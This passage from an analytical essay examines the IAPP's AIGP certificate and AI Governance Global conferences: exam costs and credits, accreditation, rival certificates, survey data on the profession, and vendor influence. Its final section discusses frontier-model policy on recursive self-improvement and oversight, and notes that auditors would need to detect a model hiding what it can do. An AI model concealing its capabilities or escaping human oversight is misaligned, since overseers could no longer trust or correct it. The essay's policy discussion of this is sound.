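| Second year's membership | $295 | none |
| **Total over two years** | **$1,239** | **$1,049** |

Membership costs less up front but $190 more over the full term, although it also brings benefits such as discounts on events and training. In 2024 the IAPP waived the maintenance fee for a non-member's first term, but the 2026 study guide mentions no waiver. The Dublin discount would have reduced these totals a little, but the conference pass, the class and the travel would have added far more.

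At 2024 prices, a candidate who failed would pay $475 or $625 to retake the exam. People who already held another IAPP certificate paid those same lower prices for their first attempt, so the AIGP was cheaper for certified privacy staff than for an engineer new to the IAPP.

Our candidate would have earned little or no credit. The IAPP gave 12 credits for the main conference, 3.5 for each half-day workshop and 13 for a training class, but the class counted only for people certified before the event. The conference hours probably did not count for the candidate either, because the two-year term starts the day after the exam.

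The conference was worth more, in credits, to people who already had the AIGP than to people trying to get it. Holders need 20 credits every two years. The two days of the conference supplied 12, and a workshop would have brought the total to 15.5. Someone who also held a privacy certificate could use the same credits for both.

Under the IAPP's 2024 rules, attending an AI conference run by anyone else also earned one credit an hour, up to 12. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, has a similar arrangement. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current* that sessions at ISACA's conference in Munich in October 2026 counted towards keeping its certificates.

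The limit on credit for practical work is harder to defend. Under the same rules, drafting AI policies, auditing systems and testing models could together earn no more than seven credits in a two-year term. A certificate holder could therefore earn more credit from two days of conference sessions than from two years of this work. The IAPP awards the conference credit for attendance, without testing whether anyone learned anything. That weakens the argument it could make for the limit, which is that continuing education should teach people something new and routine work may not.

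In the 2024 handbook, the IAPP also promised that its major events would have enough AI sessions for AIGP holders to earn the maximum credit, so a holder could earn the same credit at one of its privacy conferences.

### What the certificate shows

The IAPP describes the certificate in different ways. Its AIGP page presents it as proof that someone "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. The study guide refers more modestly to "a fundamental understanding" of AI governance, which is about as much as a multiple-choice exam can establish. The 2024 handbook described the exam as a measure of "professional competence and experience", but people with no experience can take the exam, so passing it does not demonstrate experience.

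According to the 2025 Body of Knowledge, most exam questions test whether candidates can remember, understand, apply or analyse something. The exam mostly leaves out evaluating and creating, which are higher levels on the scale the IAPP uses. Yet the Body of Knowledge also calls for AI governance professionals to "create and implement" policies. Multiple-choice questions can test whether candidates recognise a good policy, but not whether they can write one that a sales department will follow.

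At the retailer with the recruitment tool, an AIGP holder should know that the AI Act treats hiring as high-risk, that someone must test the tool for bias, and that certain terms in the vendor's contract need attention. The certificate does not show that this person could spot a weakness in the vendor's bias audit or persuade the head of human resources to give up a tool the department likes.

The IAPP does recognize experience with one award, the Fellow of Information Privacy. It requires three years of continuous work, at least half of it on data privacy, and references from three peers. The AIGP can be one of the two certificates an applicant needs. The IAPP has no equivalent award for experience in AI governance.

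Hughes argued for the training partly as a way of "creating a shared language for AI governance", which is probably the best argument for the certificate. On the retailer's committee, a lawyer may take "bias" to mean unlawful discrimination, while a data scientist takes it to mean a systematic error in the model's output. They could approve a tool without noticing that they had checked it for different things. An exam is a reasonable way to test whether people know the same terms. For example, one of the study guide's sample questions asks for the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment.

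A shared vocabulary helps only if the other people on the committee learn it too. The IAPP recommended the certificate to data scientists and model operations teams as well as lawyers, but there is no public breakdown of who holds it. People can also learn the vocabulary for free from the Body of Knowledge and the IAPP's glossary, though passing the exam gives an employer some assurance that they have learned it.

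The association has since tried to describe AI governance work itself in *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, 2026). The framework sets out more roles, responsibilities, skills and knowledge than one exam for everybody can test, with separate parts for executives and for other professionals.

### Accreditation and rival certificates

The AIGP is not accredited. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that checks certification programmes against an international standard, has accredited four of the IAPP's privacy certificates, and the IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists them. The general handbook states that the AIGP follows "the same rigorous policies and procedures", which may well be true, but ANAB has not confirmed it. The IAPP's FAQ page is confusing because it attributes ANAB's recognition to "IAPP's certifications" without mentioning the exceptions.

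On *The International Association of Privacy Professionals*, its page on a site for digital certificates, the IAPP says that its Canadian and Asian privacy certificates do not yet have enough test data for accreditation. It does not explain why the AIGP is not accredited. Some competitors do have accreditation. TRECCERT, a certification company, says that ANAB has accredited its personal certificates in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It says ANAB checks whether the exam reflects an analysis of the job and whether the certification process is impartial.

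ISACA's existing AI certificates, for auditors, security managers and risk staff, are for people who already have a related qualification. Candidates for the risk certificate must hold one of 25 other certificates, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption*. Employers therefore know that holders had a grounding in risk or security before earning it. The AIGP is broader and easier to enter, which suits a compliance officer or procurement manager with no such qualification.

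The competition is about to become more direct. Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* that ISACA plans to launch a certificate in AI governance itself in early 2027 and is already taking applications for the trial version. ISC2, a cybersecurity association, expects to launch an AI security certificate at about the same time and wants 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam, according to Poireault (2026) in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*.

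Before starting an IAPP exam, candidates must agree not to "create or contribute to" competing certification efforts for three years, so some of the people best placed to help ISACA may not be free to do so. If the first AIGP candidates signed the same terms in April 2024, they are bound until April 2027, and later candidates for longer.

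## Is the series helping to build an AI governance profession?

An established profession usually has a shared body of knowledge, credentials, recognised jobs, a code of conduct and the power to keep unqualified people out. AI governance has acquired some of these since 2023.

| Mark of a profession | AI governance at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Yes: the IAPP's Body of Knowledge, NIST's framework, the AI Act and international standards |
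| Credentials | Yes: the AIGP and several rivals, with more due in 2027 |
| Jobs | Partly: some dedicated posts, but much of the work is an addition to another job |
| Code of conduct | None that binds everybody who does the work |
| Power to exclude | None: anyone can use the title |

Privacy work doesn't require a licence either, but the GDPR obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The AI Act creates no equivalent post, so companies decide for themselves whether to have an AI governance manager. Casovan asked whether every organisation needs one when introducing the IAPP's skills framework in September 2026.

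For the framework, the IAPP collected public job profiles between January and July 2026 and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance (checking that systems do what their makers claim). Many of the profiles overlapped. Casovan thinks the field is starting to settle around these types, though "the rules of play are still in flux". This looks to me like several occupations with a common vocabulary, because the framework includes both lawyers who review AI contracts and engineers who test models for bias, and neither could do the other's job.

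The conference's contribution is hard to isolate. A company that hired an AI governance manager in 2025 may have done so because of the AI Act, a customer's questions or an embarrassing chatbot error, and it would probably have hired someone even if the Dublin conference had not taken place. The series has more plausibly helped people in these jobs find each other and compare methods.

### What the IAPP's surveys found

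Many of the figures about the field come from the IAPP. For its 2023 report on professionalising AI governance, produced with the accountancy firm EY, it surveyed more than 500 of its members between May and July that year. According to the IAPP, privacy departments ranked AI governance second among their priorities, up from ninth in 2022. Its press release said 57% of privacy departments had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance. Among respondents already using AI, 57% also reported lacking control over how their organisations deployed it.

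The fullest account of the workforce is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP and Credo AI. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered its survey in spring 2024, so the figures were already a year old when it came out. Of these, 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, and 39% had a committee for it. Privacy had the main responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Very few had a separate AI governance department. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, which the IAPP wrote with FTI, is more a guide to methods than a survey.

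Teams were mostly small, and 64% of respondents thought the budget was too low. On average, respondents expected to need 9.8 people for AI governance over the next year. Only 10 of 671 said they would need nobody, which the IAPP and Credo AI took as a sign that almost everyone was short of staff. But only 8% said their organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. Companies may have been giving the work mostly to people they already employed, which would explain both answers, so the staffing figure is poor evidence of many new jobs.

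Treasury & Risk (2025) highlighted that many organisations were struggling to put their governance into practice and report on it. About half the respondents said their organisations did not understand AI, and about half said the same of their obligations. 61% had no tangible measures of AI governance to report.

In the newest survey, nearly 600 people chose their top three risks from a list, and 81% picked at least one geopolitical risk (LaLonde and Jones, 2026, *Digital Risk Report 2026*). These risks included conflicting national rules and governments giving governance a lower priority. LaLonde and Jones add that organisations are giving it a lower priority too, probably in part because they fear being left behind. This is awkward for the profession because its jobs depend so much on employers' choices.

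The IAPP does not seem to time its research for AI Governance Global. The 2025 report came out a month before the Dublin conference, and the risk report came out almost three weeks after the Seattle conference. But the 2024 guide came out in June, the month of the Brussels conference, and the skills framework came out eight days before Seattle, so those two may have been timely for delegates.

### Who is in charge, and what they earn

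Security chiefs give a different account of who runs AI governance. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 security chiefs by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. At companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the security chief most often had primary accountability (26%), followed by the chief information officer (20%). At companies with $1 billion to $10 billion, the chief information officer came first (38%). At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI came first (22%), though only 73 respondents worked at companies that large.

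Between 15% and 19% said no single executive was accountable. In *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, Coker (2026) also concluded from the study that accountability "remains unsettled".

The surveys probably disagree partly because the IAPP asked a community full of privacy staff and IANS asked security chiefs. The questions also differed, with the IAPP asking about departments and IANS about executives. A privacy department can do the daily work while the chief information officer is accountable for it. Even so, neither survey supports the idea that AI governance generally belongs to privacy.

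Even so, privacy staff do much of the AI governance work. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report* (2024) found that 55% of them worked in departments with AI governance responsibilities. They may now be doing this work in smaller teams. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier.

AI governance work pays well, at least among people who answer the IAPP's surveys. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) is based on more than 1,600 responses from over 60 countries, collected in March and April 2025. Median pay was $123,000 for people who worked only in privacy, $151,800 for those only in AI governance and $169,700 for those who did both. In the technology sector, people in technical AI governance roles earned a median of $221,000, compared with $205,000 for those in legal and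 compliance roles.

According to the IAPP's infographic for the same report, AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certificate. I would not read much into this, because a senior lawyer in New York is probably more likely than a junior analyst in Lisbon to have an employer who will pay for the exam, and would earn more than the analyst even without the certificate. Kanthasamy and Jones acknowledge that their figures on certificates are not meant to prove causation, but still conclude that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable.

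At least 77% of the people in the pay survey held an IAPP certificate, so it provides little information about AI governance staff with no connection to the association. The governance surveys have a similar problem. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) openly invited people to take part and told them that AI risk management had reached a "critical inflection point". People who agree with that are more likely to reply, so the surveys probably overstate how many companies have AI governance and how much they value it.

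There is little independent data on jobs. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) counts one governance position for every seven roles building AI, and notes that many job postings don't mention the EU AI Act. Vanta sells compliance software and benefits if companies believe there is a gap, but a count of job postings doesn't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Nobody has established the right ratio, and a team building a medical device might need more governance specialists than a team of the same size improving a warehouse forecast.

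The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson treats data privacy and AI governance as one job market. In its *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026), 25% of respondents named low advertised pay as their biggest obstacle to finding a new role. That is hard to reconcile with a severe staff shortage, because employers who badly need people normally offer higher pay.

### The commercial interests

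Hardly anyone seems to have published criticism of AI Governance Global itself. The commercial objections concern the IAPP's AI work. The best-known scholarly criticism is about privacy compliance in general and applies to AI governance only by analogy.

The IAPP has a commercial conflict of interest because it sells the training that its surveys report a need for. The 2025 report includes a recommendation from Heather Domin, an AIGP holder and executive at the technology company HCLTech, that "having the AIGP would help position you well amongst other candidates".

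In the IAPP's defence, it also publishes figures that don't help it sell training. The share of respondents who named a lack of training and certification as a challenge fell from 33% in 2023 to 13% in the spring 2024 survey. The IAPP's own training and exam may explain some of the fall, although the wording of the question may also have differed between the two surveys. And the IANS survey, in which the IAPP had no part, found many companies with nobody in charge.

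The need for competent people is probably real, but it is less clear whether the certificate meets it. A useful test would compare companies that employ AIGP holders with similar ones that don't, to see which catch more faulty tools before launch, though apparently no such study exists.

Companies with something to sell are also involved at every stage. AI developers have supplied advisers and keynote speakers, and Credo AI co-published the main study of the profession. Transcend ran a survey from its booth at the IAPP's 2026 Global Summit. *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the IAPP Global Summit* (Transcend, 2026) concluded that AI governance infrastructure was lagging behind deployment, which is the problem Transcend's products address. The IAPP is fairly open about this market: *RegTech Report 2026* (Jones, 2026) describes the sellers of compliance software as "highly motivated vendors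 keen to secure new customers".

The conferences have good reason to invite these companies, because people who run governance at a large AI developer know things that a regulator or professor can't teach. Regulators, academics and advocates have spoken at the conferences too. I think the greater danger is how the field comes to describe its purpose. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Joe Jones of the IAPP and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI write of "removing the barriers to their AI adoption", meaning adoption by businesses. That argument helps to win a budget, as Castic and Ruehr noticed in Boston in 2023. But a governance manager who wins one by promising faster adoption will find it harder to tell the head of human resources to drop a hiring tool.

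### Do privacy skills suit AI risks?

IAPP and Credo AI conclude that privacy departments, and ethics and compliance departments, are "likely the better choice" to lead AI governance. They base this on how confident respondents felt. Where privacy departments led, 67% were at least somewhat confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led.

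This is weak evidence. None of the Act's duties applied in spring 2024, so nobody had been able to test that confidence. Many respondents were probably judging their own department. An engineer who knows how a model can fail may also have good reason to be less confident than a lawyer.

The report's case studies are more informative. Randstad, a recruitment company, has much the same problem as the retailer with the hiring tool, but on a far larger scale. Its legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that machine learning could have legal consequences. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote a set of AI principles the following year. At Mastercard, a team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens AI projects. It sends any that may be high-risk to a council co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief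 AI and data officer. IBM gave its privacy office responsibility for AI, adapted the office's privacy assessment tool and added technical specialists.

Cohere, which develops its own models, has a Responsible Machine Learning team that includes specialists in safety modelling and AI security. Lawyers on the team connect the specialists' work to what regulators and customers expect. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS lets any employee join a "purple team", which attacks AI tools to find weaknesses and works out how to fix them.

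These examples suggest that a privacy department can run the process if people with technical knowledge do the testing, and that a company building its own models needs more of those people. But the companies supplied these accounts, and companies rarely volunteer their failures. Navrina Singh, who runs Credo AI, says in the same report that impact assessments are "inconsistent across organizations" because several departments share the work. Her company sells a remedy, but her complaint fits what attendees in Boston heard in 2025 about uneven assessments.

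### The danger of paperwork

Scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether privacy professionals change what companies do. The law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were fairly hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found, especially in the United States and Germany, influential officers who did more than the law required, asked what customers would expect and placed privacy staff inside business units.

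Ari Waldman, also a law professor, came to a much darker conclusion in *Industry Unbound* (2021), after interviews and fieldwork in the technology industry. Waldman found that many privacy staff cared about privacy and worked hard, but that their work mostly protected the company. They produced policies, assessments and training records, which the company could show to a regulator as proof of compliance. Meanwhile, engineers designed products with little regard for privacy. Waldman drew on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had shown that American courts often accepted a company's anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that it did not discriminate.

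The two accounts can both be true, because a chief privacy officer can have a sophisticated view of privacy that never affects the product. Bamberger and Mulligan mostly spoke to respected people at the top of the field, who described what they were trying to do. Waldman also spoke to engineers and found that little of this reached them.

Waldman's criticism applies easily to the IAPP's AI programme, although both books predate it. The retailer's committee could have a complete impact assessment, a bias audit and a signature from the head of human resources, and still be using a tool that unfairly rejects older applicants. If someone sued, these documents might help the retailer more than the applicants.

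The best reply is that outsiders also use records to find out what went wrong. After the Seattle conference, Houlihan wanted each use of AI to have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval (*What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*). Houlihan works for Ireland's investment agency, which encourages American companies to expand there. A company could meet all three requirements only on paper, but an applicant's lawyer or a regulator would at least know whom to question and what the company had known.

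I want to know how often a committee has refused a tool or made a vendor change it. The IAPP's surveys are little help, and the 61% of respondents who lacked tangible measures would probably struggle to answer.

### Severe risks from frontier models

The IAPP's writers cover the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan explained to members in *A view from DC* why American policy was moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones until the loop sustains itself.

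Earlier laws, including California's SB 53 and the strictest tier of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, treat a model as a finished object that people can examine at set points. They decide which models to cover based on the amount of computing power used to train them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, and a single examination before release can miss risks that arise during development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had warned in November that public evidence could not rule out AI research accelerating so much within a couple of years that people could no longer understand new systems and respond to their risks in time.

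The newer proposals therefore try to control the speed of development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed risk assessments during training and internal use, outside evaluators inside the companies, and testers who can block a model. He also wants a limit of 60 to 90 days on using a new model to improve its successors. A bill in the House of Representatives would require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their research and how much people still oversee it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that recursive self-improvement "remains a loosely defined concept", which will make any such law hard to write.

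This is a clear briefing on a difficult subject, but its proposals are mainly about what a few developers do inside their own laboratories, and the retailer's governance manager has no part in that. Casovan had argued two days earlier that the people who buy, use and govern AI also have a "crucial role". That is true of a hiring tool, but a customer can't see how a developer uses an unreleased model, and few customers are large enough to demand to know.

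Casovan was looking for a "middle road" between people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about systems already in use. At the IAPP's Europe Congress in November, Casovan had discussed the difference on a panel with Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Anahita Valakche of Microsoft. The panelists thought both kinds of risk mattered, but there was concern that fear of catastrophe could overshadow current problems.

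At AI Governance Global, the opposite has mostly been true. Attendees wrote little about the 2023 alignment panel, and Roccia heard less about existential risks in Dublin in 2025. The worry may still be fair about the debate in Washington or San Francisco.

Casovan found common ground in the idea that people should direct AI's growth, stay involved throughout a system's life and carry out independent audits. I am not sure the agreement goes very deep. Keeping a person involved in hiring means giving a recruiter the time and authority to overrule a score, and we know roughly how to do that. METR worries that AI research could become too fast for anyone to follow, in which case keeping a person involved would achieve little.

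The two groups may end up working together on audits. California has begun to regulate AI auditors, and its expert group wants them to have a role in overseeing self-improving systems. The IAPP already counts assurance among its eight types of AI governance work, and its members know how to plan an audit, keep the evidence and deal with a regulator. To audit a frontier developer, they would also need colleagues who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, which neither a privacy background nor the AIGP teaches.
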